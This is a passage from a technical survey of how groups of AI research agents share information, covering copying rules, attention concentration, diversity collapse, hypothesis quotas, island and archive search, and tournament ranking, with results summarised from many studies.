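Copying at random can lead agents to a better solution than copying the best one. Suppose agents hold solutions A, B and C, in rising order of score. A small change to B would lead to the best solution, E, while a small change to C leads only to D, which scores between C and E. If everyone copies the best solution before searching further, they all move to C, find D and stop. If they copy at random, some of the agents at A move to B, and one of them may find E.

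Random copying can also lose the best solution. Wu's own example has the peaks the other way round, with D next to B and E next to C. If agents copy every round, those at B may find D first, and everyone at C may then move to D before anyone has found E. Copying the best would keep the whole group at C until it found E. With longer gaps between copying rounds, agents have time to find both D and E before they compare them. The effect of the copying rule therefore depends on how often agents copy.

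Wu also mixed the two kinds of agent. The mixed community finished between the other two. Its agents that copied the best did well early and later benefited from what the random copiers found. A swarm operator can prevent this free-riding by having a program choose which solution each agent copies. However, the simulation used exact scores, and with noisy scores some of the solutions that seemed better would not be.

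### Sixteen language models on a grid

He and colleagues ran the grid game with groups of 16 agents based on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They used Mason and Watts's eight networks and 60 new landscapes at three levels of difficulty. Each landscape had one highest point worth 100, and the harder ones also had up to eight lower peaks. For comparison, they tested a program that chose cells at random and two conventional search programs, which fitted a statistical map to the same information and used a formula to choose the next cell. With two versions of the language-model agents, this made five types of player and 2,400 games.

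In the default version, agents picked the centre of the grid for 7,677 of their 7,680 first choices, so the 16 agents in a group almost always learned the payoff of the same cell. On the hardest landscapes, about 5 percent of cells paid 80 or more, so one cell has roughly a 5 percent chance of paying that much. Sixteen cells picked at random have a 56 percent chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

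The second version differed by one sentence in the first round. That sentence told each agent to "choose your guess uniformly at random from the grid", and it raised the average payoff over the game by 9.44 points, while the best and worst of the eight networks differed by less than three points for every type of artificial player. Groups told to randomise came within a point of the maximum in 62 to 76 percent of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 25 to 54 percent for the default groups.

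Random starts also made the agents' earnings depend on the network. Default agents earned about the same in every network, probably because they spent the early rounds moving apart and had little to tell each other. With random starts, each extra step between agents lowered earnings by 1.37 points, so shorter paths helped, as they had with people. By the last round, the network had no detectable effect on payoffs for any of the artificial players. He and colleagues also found no sign that longer paths became useful on harder landscapes, although Lazer and Friedman's simulation would suggest that they should.

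Players in the game earn points in every round, which favours fast communication because finding a decent peak quickly raises their total. A research swarm mostly needs one very good result at the end. Every network was also sparse, with each agent seeing three of the other 15, so the experiment can't show what happens when everyone reads everything.

He and colleagues counted an agent as copying when it chose a cell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. By that measure, the default agents copied 77 percent of the time and the randomised ones 86 percent, compared with 54 percent for people. By the last round, the agents were on average only two or three cells apart, while people were about ten apart. The copying figures partly reflect this convergence, because two agents that stay on the same peak count as copying each other every round even if neither responds to the other.

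The agents also seemed less selective than people in their copying. The correlation between copying and earnings was 0.69 among people, but only 0.25 for the default agents and 0.42 for the randomised ones. He and colleagues suggest that the agents imitated positions without much regard to payoff. The correlation could also be low because default groups often gathered on a mediocre peak, where even careful copying gains little. Random starts raised the correlation without changing the copying instructions, which fits that explanation.

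Selectivity matters because Wu's rule works only if agents never copy something worse. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* (2026) studied people searching together for a moving resource and identified copying by payoff as the main driver of group success. Copying neighbours regardless of payoff also reduces variety, but without any benefit.

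The conventional search programs did better than either version of the language model and reached near-maximum payoffs in 91 to 99 percent of games. When a project involves choosing only a few numbers, such as a learning rate and a batch size, an operator may get better results by letting such a program choose the next experiment. All the language-model results come from one model with one prompt, so another model might not start at the centre.

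### A mistaken agent at the centre

A few agents can hold most of the influence even in a network with many links. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one of those agents is confident and wrong. It distinguishes what an agent could read from what influences it. An agent with a limited context can't take in every message, so it concentrates on the most prominent sources.

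In their model, agent i gives source j a score sᵢⱼ, which is higher if i sees many of j's messages and if other influential agents read j. The share of i's attention that goes to j is

Cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σ sᵢₖ^(1/β), summed over all sources k

The number β is the *attention width*. If an agent has three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then with β = 1 they get 50, 30 and 20 percent of its attention. With β = 0.3, the first source gets 81 percent and the last gets 4 percent. With β = 3, the shares are nearly equal, at 39, 33 and 29 percent. In the experiments, the system used these shares to decide which messages to put in each agent's prompt.

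When attention is narrow and one pair of agents dominates, the group's estimate is at most about as accurate as one from eight independent agents, however many members the group has. This limit comes from concentrated influence alone, and any errors the agents already share would lower it further.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 12 hidden-profile problems, in which each of 24 agents held a different clue, and on Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a hidden werewolf. They placed a confident but mistaken agent at the centre of the first network and the werewolf at the centre of the second. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points on the hidden-profile problems and by 61 in Werewolf. All the agents in each group ran on the same small model, so the central agent's influence came from its position. When they removed the mistaken source, accuracy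 no longer collapsed at narrow attention.

They also tested a rule that evens out influence without widening attention. The system divides each source's share by a penalty before choosing what agents read. After every round, it multiplies the penalty by the total attention the source received. If a source received as much attention as five agents have to give, its penalty grows fivefold, while a neglected source's penalty shrinks. On the hidden-profile problems, this raised accuracy under narrow attention from 10 to 61 percent during the discussion. In Werewolf, which had fewer rounds, accuracy rose only from 5 to 18 percent.

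These effects are large, but the experiment put the mistake where it would do the most damage. The equalising rule would hold back a correct central agent just as strongly. Putting stronger agents at the centre can also help. Liu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in a colouring puzzle where neighbouring agents had to choose different colours. Having the strong models at the centre rather than the edge led to 1.5 fewer conflicts with eight agents and 10.6 fewer with fifty.

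*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems*, an experiment with 1,620 people, found that centralised networks let people learn without herding because those at the edge stayed fairly independent. The benefit appeared only when links ran both ways, and was absent when people at the edge mostly read what those at the centre posted, as on many online platforms. A swarm's leaderboard is closer to the one-way kind, since every agent reads the top entry but the agent that posted it need not read the others' entries.

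An operator could apply the equalising rule to a shared forum by showing each agent a few of the least-read posts alongside the top result. This would get a minority hypothesis some readers, but nobody has tested it on agents doing research.

### What happens when agents discuss proposals

Chen and colleagues' study of diversity collapse used a task closer to research. Groups of agents each discussed one of 20 AI research topics and wrote a single proposal. For every arrangement, 50 separate groups worked on each topic, producing 1,000 proposals per arrangement and more than 10,000 in all. Most of the groups ran on DeepSeek-V3. The Vendi scores compare proposals from different groups, so a low score means that separate discussions of the same topic tended to produce similar proposals.

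Increasing the group size from three agents to seven added little variety. The Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which implies that the total score, a measure of the effective number of ideas, rose by only about 6 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3. This may be because a group of seven still writes only one proposal. The result suggests that an operator with 21 agents would get more variety from seven groups of three than from three groups of seven.

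The roles assigned in the prompts made a bigger difference. Groups made up only of early-career researchers had the most varied proposals, with a Vendi score of 8.08. Groups of experts from different fields had the least varied, at 4.65, although an operator might choose such a group for its variety. Chen and colleagues think the experts settled on safe, general ideas that all of them could accept. Proposals from groups in which a senior expert led junior agents also clustered tightly, much like those from groups with no roles.

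Chen and colleagues conclude that proposals become less varied when expertise comes with a hierarchy or with fixed roles. Seniority alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because senior roles produced more varied proposals than junior ones when all the agents could talk as equals.

The least varied groups also got the highest marks for quality. The interdisciplinary experts scored 8.50 out of 10. Groups that mixed ranks scored 8.32 and kept much of their variety. The early-career groups scored 7.88, though they came first on one part of the assessment, how workable the proposals were. DeepSeek-V3 itself gave all these marks, and a model may well give higher marks to the sort of proposal it tends to write. Human experts checked only the diversity measure. Even if the marks are accurate, the best set for an operator depends on how the proposals will be used. Someone who will test ten proposals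 and keep the best one can accept a lower average in exchange for more variety, but someone who will fund a single proposal unseen probably can't.

Chen and colleagues also compared ordinary discussion with two ways of limiting it. In the first, the *nominal group technique*, members write down their ideas before they see anyone else's. Management researchers developed it for human committees, where people struggle to think of ideas while listening to others and tend to stay near the first suggestion. Language models have the second problem too. Groups that wrote first began with more varied ideas than groups using either of the other two methods.

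In the second arrangement, the system split the agents into new random subgroups every round. Agents saw only what their own subgroup wrote, but remembered it when they moved on, so ideas spread gradually. These groups became more varied partway through and had the most disagreement in the later rounds, as rated by a language model. At the end, a leader wrote the proposal after reading only the last few rounds, so the leader would never see a minority hypothesis that came up early and then dropped out of the discussion.

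The benefits depended on the model. With the reasoning model o1-mini, subgroups seemed to lower diversity, although the agents' roles also differed in that comparison. GPT-5.1's proposals varied little under every arrangement Chen and colleagues tried, possibly because its agents had few differences for limited communication to preserve.

### When communication adds variety

In two experiments with working agents, agents that communicated found a wider range of things than agents that did not. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) presents ASCollab, a system of 16 agents that look for new findings in large datasets. It ran for 40 rounds on genetic and clinical data from three kinds of cancer. The agents had different specialities and working styles. They could search an archive of accepted findings, invite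 one another to collaborate, and review one another's reports for originality and soundness. In each round, the better half of the reports entered the archive.

For comparison, the same number of agents worked with the same computing budget but without the archive or any contact with each other. A specialist rated the 25 top-ranked findings from each group. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings were near-duplicates, so the researchers filtered them to get 25 different ones. ASCollab's top 25 contained no duplicates, involved a wider range of genes, and got higher ratings for novelty and quality.

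Because ASCollab's agents were in contact with each other, they could avoid such repeats and build on earlier work. One agent extended another's finding about two genes into a broader account of how a type of cell death might matter in kidney cancer. Other scientists later independently published part of that account.

The comparison removed the archive, the list of agents and the collaborations at once, so any of them could account for the gain. A plain list of topics already covered might have prevented most of the duplicates. The ratings are subjective, the agents ran on the now outdated GPT-4o, and nobody has tested the findings in a laboratory.

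Anthropic compared the two approaches by having agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Forty-five agents received identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. Other agents worked alone, each in an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the communicating agents found 266 flaws and the isolated ones found 21. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists.

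However, the communicating agents used 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while the isolated agents used 6.5 million. The isolated agents also had to look in the core code, and about half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Anthropic judged that the two methods needed a similar number of tokens per flaw within the core code.

Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the communicating agents found more than half of the flaws that the isolated agents found. They also found 254 that the isolated agents missed, while the isolated agents found nine that they missed. Those nine are still interesting, because the larger, communicating team had four times the budget and was free to search the same code. Its agents went wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, built tools to find them and specialised. The isolated agents had to stay where the operator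 had put them, and some of the flaws they found were in places the others had left. The difference may therefore come more from assigning search areas than from preventing communication.

In both experiments, a finding counted only if it was new, so reading about another agent's discovery gave an agent reason to look elsewhere. In the August 2026 jailbreak experiment, all the agents tried to raise the same score and could see which method was ahead. A swarm working toward a single score might get some of ASCollab's benefit by sharing what agents have tried but hiding how well each attempt scored.

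### Separate, exchange, separate again

A designer could combine these results in a schedule with four steps:

1. A program gives each agent or small group a different hypothesis. The agents can see which hypotheses the others have, to avoid duplicates, but not the results. They keep working until each hypothesis has had enough runs to tell a real difference from luck.
2. Every agent posts its data, logs and failed runs as well as its score. The system spreads readers over the posts instead of sending everyone to the top one.
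3. The agents separate again in new groups. They can borrow parts of other methods, and a program decides who changes direction, choosing at random among the methods that did better.
4. The steps repeat, with less time apart in each round, until the remaining differences are too small to matter.

Researchers have tested most of these parts, but on very different tasks.

| Part of the schedule | Closest test | What remains open |
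|---|---|---|
| Different starting points | Language models on a grid (He and colleagues) | Gains on real research have been inconsistent |
| Writing ideas before discussion | Research proposals (Chen and colleagues) | Nobody ran the proposed experiments |
| Contact only in some rounds | People looking for short tours (Bernstein and colleagues) | The benefit vanished when people could reload their best tour |
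| Evening out who gets read | Small models with a mistaken agent at the centre (*Social Networks of LLM Agents*) | The rule may also hold back a central agent that is right |
| Copying a better method at random | Simulation (Wu) | Real scores are noisy |

Some evidence also supports having agents explore alone before they pool their findings. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which networks that gradually grew denser could beat any fixed network because their members worked in this order. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) suggests that early contact is harmless if it doesn't lead to copying. In its model, groups worked on solutions together for some of ten rounds and copied the best member for the rest. With even one round of collaboration first, fully connected groups beat groups arranged in a line, both on their best solution and on average. If so, agents could discuss problems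 and share tools from the start, as long as they didn't adopt one another's hypotheses.

The fork-and-flush experiments came close to the full cycle. Agents gained from separating again even though they kept the leader's files, much like people who could reload their best tour. But the experiments did not test the exchange step, because the leader's files replaced the other agents' files.

No published experiment has compared the whole schedule with constant contact, using research agents and the same budget for both. The best length for the phases of separate work is also unknown. Three rounds worked well for people adjusting a tour, but a training run can take hours, and a hypothesis may need several runs before its score is informative. A proper test would need many swarms under each condition.

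## Reserving experiments and time for less favoured hypotheses

Agents that work apart for a while can still all choose the same hypothesis once they compare results. A *quota* prevents this by reserving a minimum share of agents, experiments or archive places for a hypothesis, however poorly it currently ranks. The argument for quotas comes from the philosophy of science. Most of the tests use coding agents that apply evolutionary search to programs, and so far the tests support quotas less strongly than the argument does.

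### Why some agents should work on the less likely hypothesis

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines the chemists of 1787 choosing between two theories of burning. At first, the phlogiston theory has a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry has 0.49. Lavoisier then performs an experiment that reverses the figures, and once the news has spread, every chemist changes sides. Each of them has followed the evidence correctly, but at every moment the whole community is working on one theory and neglecting another that is almost as likely to be true.

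Kitcher concludes that a scientist can reasonably work on a theory that everyone considers inferior, as long as colleagues are working on the better one. In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, physics seemed to rule out Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. The geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be broadly right.

A small example shows the size of the benefit. Suppose that exactly one of two hypotheses is true. The favourite has a probability of 0.7 and its rival 0.3. If n agents work on the true hypothesis, they establish it with probability 1 − exp(−0.3n). One agent would succeed 26 percent of the time, three agents 59 percent and nine agents 93 percent, so each extra agent adds less than the one before. With n of nine agents on the favourite, the group's chance of success is

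0.7 · (1 − exp(−0.3n)) + 0.3 · (1 − exp(−0.3(9 − n)))

| Agents on the favourite | Agents on the rival | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.75 |

When all nine agents work on the favoured hypothesis, the last three add only 7 percentage points to the group's chance of success. They would add 18 points if they worked on the rival hypothesis instead.

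Kitcher gives a general formula for returns of this shape. With N agents, probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a rate k (0.3 in the example), the best number to put on the favourite is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

which comes to 5.9 here. The second term grows as the favourite pulls ahead, and at some point the group should stop dividing. Nine agents should all work on the favourite once its probability passes about 0.92, and a group of only three should do so even at 0.7.

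An operator can benefit from splitting agents between hypotheses without knowing the exact probability of each. Suppose the favourite's real probability is 0.9, but the operator believes it is 0.7 and assigns six agents to it and three to the alternative. The group then succeeds 81 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent if all nine agents worked on the favourite. If 0.7 is correct, the same split raises the success rate by 11 percentage points.

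Kitcher also considers approaches that need a critical mass. Suppose that four agents are always enough to establish a true hypothesis, while two would succeed half the time and one only 16 percent of the time. If eight of nine agents work on the favoured hypothesis and one works on the alternative, the chance of success is 75 percent, but splitting them five and four makes success certain. In such cases, a single agent on the minority hypothesis achieves little, and the operator should reserve either enough agents to reach the critical mass or none.

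### Prizes as a way of dividing the work

Kitcher shows that ambition can sometimes divide human scientists between hypotheses without anyone directing them. Suppose that whoever makes the discovery wins a prize, and that everyone working on the successful hypothesis is equally likely to make it. If all nine work on the favourite, each has a 0.65/9, or 7.3 percent, chance of winning. One who moves to the rival has a 7.8 percent chance, so somebody moves. A second person would have a 6.8 percent chance by moving and an 8.0 percent chance by staying, so the other eight stay. With this split, the group has a 71 percent chance of success. Selfish scientists therefore do better than truth-seekers who all pick the likelier hypothesis, but worse than they would with the best split.

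Ambition can also fail to draw anyone away from the favourite. In the critical-mass example, the first person to leave would have less than a 5 percent chance of the prize, compared with nearly 8 percent for staying. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move several people at once.

Science offers a similar prize under its *priority rule*, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains the rule as a way to spread resources across research programmes. It suits cases, such as scientific discovery, in which a second success adds little to what society gained from the first.

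Strevens compared the priority rule with a scheme called Marge, which rewards scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. In the example with nine agents, where only one of the hypotheses can be true, Marge leads to the best split of six and three. But when two projects could both succeed, Marge rewards some successes that come second, and Strevens argues that the priority rule then does better because it draws more people to the stronger project.

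These schemes depend on scientists knowing what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easy project and a harder one under the Marge scheme. With full information, they divided themselves well between the two. In other runs, each scientist could see only the colleagues within a certain distance. When the visible area shrank to about 37 percent of the whole, most scientists chose the easy project, and below about 13 percent all of them did. The easy project looked understaffed because they could see few of the people already working on it. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that the priority rule would make the crowding worse.

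A swarm operator can solve that problem by posting how many agents are working on each hypothesis, or by skipping the incentives and assigning agents directly. Muldoon and Weisberg's other objection is harder to meet. Nobody knows how a project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it, and a probability such as 0.7 can only be somebody's opinion. In a swarm, that opinion probably comes from the same model that chose the favourite. The operator could compensate by assigning somewhat more agents to rival hypotheses than the model's probabilities suggest.

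### Four ways to allocate runs

Four kinds of program can enforce a quota during a search, and they reserve different things.

| Rule | What the operator supplies | What a minority hypothesis gets |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | A list of hypotheses and a minimum share for each | A fixed share of the runs |
| Upper confidence bound | A list of hypotheses and a score for every run | Extra runs while little is known about it |
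| Islands | A number of separate populations and a schedule for exchange | Time to improve before it meets the leader |
| Archive | Categories for sorting candidates | A stored copy of its best version |

A **floor** guarantees each hypothesis a minimum share of runs. Before each run, the program checks whether any hypothesis has had less than this minimum. If one has, the program tests it. Otherwise it tests the hypothesis with the best record. With five hypotheses and a floor of 5 percent, the leader gets at most 80 of every 100 runs and each rival gets at least five. A looser version is *epsilon-greedy* exploration, a bandit strategy that usually picks the leader and occasionally picks at random. The coding agent OpenEvolve includes an epsilon-greedy step, according to *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026).

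Five runs may not be enough to learn anything. In the earlier example of noisy scores, measuring a method well enough to detect a one-point difference took nine runs, so it is safer to set the floor as a number of runs than as a percentage. The runs should also build on one another, because five unrelated first attempts at a rival method are weaker evidence of its potential than one attempt followed by four improvements.

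**An upper-confidence-bound rule** favours hypotheses with a short record. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard version ranks each hypothesis i by

x̄ᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

Here x̄ᵢ is the hypothesis's average score so far, nᵢ is the number of runs it has had, and t is the number of runs across all hypotheses. The program runs the hypothesis with the highest total, then recalculates.

Suppose A has averaged 0.6 over 90 runs and B has averaged 0.3 over ten. A's total is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92, and B's is 0.3 + 0.96 = 1.26, so B gets the next run. If B's average stays at 0.3, B gets 15 runs in a row before A gets another. After 10,000 runs, B would have had only about 160, compared with 500 under a 5 percent floor. The rule therefore reduces B's share of runs as evidence builds up, while a floor keeps that share from falling below 5 percent.

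A rule that gives a bonus to hypotheses with short records can go wrong in a swarm. If nine agents consult it at once, all nine will run the same hypothesis unless the program also counts runs in progress. The formula also assumes that each option has a fixed average payoff, but a new method often scores badly until agents have developed it. Renaming defeats the rule too, because ten variants of the favourite under different names each get the bonus.

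**Islands** are separate populations of programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to evolve programs, both work this way, and many later systems copy them. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for searching documents, gives a typical procedure:

1. The system divides the programs among several islands.
2. It picks a parent program on one island and has a language model alter it. The new program stays on its parent's island.
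3. After a set number of steps, it copies the best programs on each island to the neighbouring islands. It never sends on a program that has already migrated.

Migration between islands limits how long a minority hypothesis is protected from stronger competitors. *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves trading systems, arranges five islands in a ring and copies a tenth of each island's best programs to its neighbour every five generations. If copies can travel onward, a program that outperforms all the others can reach all five islands in 20 generations. A minority hypothesis that needs 30 generations to catch up would then have to compete with that program before it has caught up.

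*CodeEvolve* (2025) found in its own tests that migration was crucial to its best results, but that too much of it reduced diversity. Other systems make migration conditional. *LoongFlow* (2025) copies programs between neighbouring islands only when the difference in their diversity passes a threshold. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) shows an agent the best programs from neighbouring islands and lets the agent decide whether to use them. This may do little to protect diversity if agents copy as readily as they did in the grid game.

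A MAP-Elites archive keeps the best candidate of each kind. The operator chooses two or more features, such as a program's length and its memory use, and divides each into bands to make a grid. Each new program goes to the cell that matches its features and stays there if the cell is empty or if it outscores the program already in it. A short program can therefore stay in the archive even if every long program scores higher.

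The archive guarantees that a minority hypothesis is stored, but the hypothesis could stay there for a whole project without anyone developing it. OpenEvolve, for example, shows the language model a few programs from the grid as inspiration, but this doesn't change how the system chooses the program to edit. To reserve a share of experiments for minority hypotheses, the system must also choose some of the programs it edits from the grid's neglected cells.

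### Do islands and archives find better programs?

The clearest comparison provides little evidence that keeping an archive of varied versions helps. In *Loreley*, Chen (2026) tested three ways of improving Zstandard, a widely used file compression program. The first kept an archive and drew on it for later edits. The second always edited the current best version. The third started every attempt from the original program. Chen ran each method seven times, with 48 attempts per run, for a total of 1,008 attempts across the three methods, and scored the winning versions on tests that the agents never saw.

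The archive finished 0.135 percent behind editing the best version, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.556 percent behind to 0.161 percent ahead. It finished 0.320 percent ahead of starting afresh, but that interval also included zero. Any advantage of the archive over editing the best version was therefore probably tiny in this test. Forty-eight attempts may be too few for an archive to help, since it uses some of them on versions that are behind. Experts have also tuned Zstandard for years, which may leave few rival designs to discover.

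Islands have done better in tests by the developers of island systems. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (2026) removed parts of its system one at a time and credits its success mainly to islands and an adaptive rule for choosing parents. But developers usually tune the whole system with the islands in place, so the version without islands may do worse partly because its settings were not tuned for it.

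Separate populations also don't guarantee different ideas. The islands share a language model and often a starting program, and they can all arrive at the same method independently. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) compared two searches with ten islands each that differed only in how they managed the programs on them. One used FunSearch's method, and the other grouped programs by how they behaved when they ran. The islands in the second search differed more from one another, so variety depends on how a system sorts programs as well as on how many islands it has.

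### Ranking hypotheses before anyone tests them

Many systems rank hypotheses first and run experiments only on those near the top. A quota within the experimental phase can't help a hypothesis already excluded by the ranking.

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that proposes research hypotheses, ranks them in a tournament. A language model compares two hypotheses at a time, sometimes through a simulated debate, and the winner gains rating points from the loser. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which predicts that hypothesis A will beat hypothesis B with probability

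1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. If the judge prefers A in 60 percent of comparisons, the ratings settle about 70 points apart.

When a judge ranks hypotheses by comparing them in pairs, more comparisons make the ranking more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the judge prefers a minority hypothesis to the favourite 45 percent of the time, purely as a matter of taste. The minority hypothesis has about a 16 percent chance of winning most of 101 comparisons, and less than a 0.1 percent chance of winning most of 1,001. The extra comparisons measure the judge's taste more precisely but add no evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the operator tests only the winner, a 55–45 preference becomes a 100–0 split of the experiments. The operator could instead divide experiments according to the predicted win rates, or group similar hypotheses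 and test the best one in each group.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) uses criticism instead of a tournament. The system usually has nine agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three analysts propose experiments and the other six agents run them. The agents discuss possible directions on a forum, form teams around some of them, and criticise one another's proposals before using any computing time. Each team then ranks its queue of experiments by the effects measured so far, but moves up directions that nobody has explored much and moves down those that have repeatedly had small effects. If a team has had no success in, say, ten experiments, the agents reopen the discussion and may form new teams.

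The first adjustment acts as a modest quota by giving directions a turn because they have been neglected. But it applies only to proposals that survived criticism, and the critics run on the same model as the proposers. A hypothesis that this model rates poorly could therefore be rejected during criticism, before the quota applies.

Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with a single autoresearch agent on the small language-model training task from Karpathy's autoresearch program. Both started from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, with the same list of failed directions. AutoScientists found seven improvements in 93 experiments, though one only corrected the starting score for noise. The single agent found none in 100. It never proposed the first change that AutoScientists discovered, which was to reorder two operations inside the model, so the AutoScientists team was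 searching more widely. The team also used more language-model tokens, because Gao and colleagues matched the two systems on the number of experiments and not on the amount of reasoning.

Gao and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. Without comments between agents, the correlation for its predictions of how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma fell from 0.873 to 0.714. On a task about communication between cells, its score fell only from 0.924 to 0.908. This version had no comments on either proposals or results, so we can't tell from this test how much the criticism before experiments contributed. They also didn't test the system without its preference for neglected directions.

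In AutoScientists, all the teams apply their changes to the same current best program, which makes it hard for a truly different approach to survive. Changing the learning rate this way is easy, but if a rival design needed its own program, agents would have to build it as an edit to the current best one and would drop it unless it did better. Islands avoid this by letting each population keep its own best program.

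### A quota of time

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, reserve time instead of experiments. They extended the Station, the open research environment from the first section, to problems that have no score. They argue that without a score, agents drift toward questions that are easy to investigate and then persuade themselves that these questions matter.

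The extended Station has six agents, three based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Time passes in ticks, and each agent has one turn per tick. New agents spend their first 20 ticks without access to the others' work. Two further mechanisms keep agents on their chosen paths:

- *The Supervisor* is an agent that runs no experiments of its own. Every other agent must send it a proposal and promise to pursue that direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor can't suggest topics. If an agent wants to switch early because of bugs or negative results, the Supervisor must refuse unless the direction is impossible to continue.
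- *Meta Reflection* makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews for all the agents. Some of the prompts ask whether the agent is just following the others, and which assumptions everyone shares without questioning them.

Chung and Du describe a nearly opposite rule in the earlier version of the Station. If the top score had not improved for a set time, such as 100 ticks, the system told every agent to abandon the leading method and start from something simpler. That rule breaks up a consensus after it has formed, whereas the 60-tick promise protects individual directions before a consensus forms.

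Du and Chung tested the system on the questions behind three recent machine learning papers, with the papers' findings withheld and no internet access. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts in advance, and GPT-5.5 judged how many of these parts were rediscovered and supported with evidence in each final report. An author of one of the papers checked 66 of these judgments without knowing which system had produced the reports, and agreed with 64.

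| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing agent form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% |
| Do language-model outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% |

Codex Multiagent-v2 is an OpenAI system in which one root agent hands out work to others. Du and Chung adapted its prompt from one that OpenAI had used on a mathematical problem. They instructed the root agent to withhold the favoured hypothesis from the other agents during early exploration, keep a register of approaches, and "redirect converging agents toward underexplored mechanisms or controls". These instructions cover much of what the previous two sections recommend, yet the system recovered far fewer findings. On the planning question, the records suggest that it chose the wrong things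 to measure early on and that this hampered its later work.

The systems differed in many other ways, so their results don't establish that enforced commitment works or that asking for variety doesn't. The Station mixed models from three companies, while the Codex runs used only OpenAI's. The Station also had an internal archive of reviewed papers, different research styles for different agents, and a separate agent that wrote the final report. The Codex prompt required conclusions to survive a hostile audit and asked for narrowly stated claims, which may have produced cautious reports about a few findings, while the scoring rewarded reports that covered many. Du and Chung decline to credit the Station's decentralised organisation for the difference in results, because the models and workflows also differed.

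Differences in experiment time or amount of text are less likely explanations for the gap between the Station and Codex runs. The Codex runs had at least as much experiment time as the Station averaged. On the planning question, the full Station runs produced about twice as much text as the Codex runs. But after 100 of their 300 ticks, the Station runs had produced about the same amount of text as the Codex runs and had already recovered 72.4 percent of the findings.

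A second experiment comes closer to testing the quota. Du and Chung removed both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection on the planning question, and recovery fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent. The biggest drop was in findings that required agents to build on earlier discoveries. The overall drop is substantial, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between the Station and Codex on that question.

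It is hard to tell what caused even this result. It comes from one question with three runs per version, and the experiment removed both mechanisms at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The average project lasted 67.0 ticks with the mechanisms and 55.5 without, so agents were fairly persistent in either case. Agents deepened or checked their existing line of work after 72 percent of reflections, but there is no comparable figure for agents that had not just reflected.

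The mechanisms also protect any direction an agent chooses, popular or not. If the other five agents all proposed the same hypothesis, the Supervisor would hold them all to it for 60 ticks. The Station relies on other features for its initial variety, such as its mix of models and the isolation of new agents.

Commitment also has a drawback, because an agent that must stick with a dull question for 60 ticks wastes more time than one that can leave. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper's own findings, and gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5 for interest, judging that they dwelt on minor details. These ratings are weak evidence, since they reflect one person's taste and that person's own paper set the standard.

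Findings could also disappear late in a run. On the question about recurrent networks, reports written at tick 100 recovered an average of 26 percent of the findings about abrupt forgetting, while reports written at tick 300 recovered 7 percent. The results varied a lot between runs, so the drop may be chance. Or later work may have crowded the earlier findings out of the report, in which case minority results need reserved space there too.

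### Misleading categories and refuted hypotheses

A quota protects only the differences that its categories capture. RankEvolve sorts programs into cells by code length and by how many edits separate them from the rest of the population. MadEvolve uses code length and the distance between embeddings. These features are easy to compute but have little to do with the hypothesis behind a program. If two rival methods of similar length land in the same cell, the archive keeps only the higher scorer. It can therefore lose a minority hypothesis and still look diverse, because versions of the same method can occupy separate cells when their code differs in length.

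*LEVI* (2026) shows how much the categories matter. On two scheduling problems, it measured the variety of the programs left in its archives by the average distance between their embeddings. Of the three versions compared, the one with less informative categories had the smallest distances, 0.054 and 0.068. The version without LEVI's usual starting programs had the largest, 0.090 and 0.146, but it filled many cells with low-scoring programs. The full system fell in between and combined variety with high scores. Variety alone is therefore not a good target, because an archive can increase it by collecting bad programs.

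Sorting candidates by what they predict or how they behave would be better, as in the comparison of ten-island searches. An operator could group research hypotheses that predict the same result for the next experiment. This takes more work than counting lines of code, and it depends on someone stating the predictions clearly.

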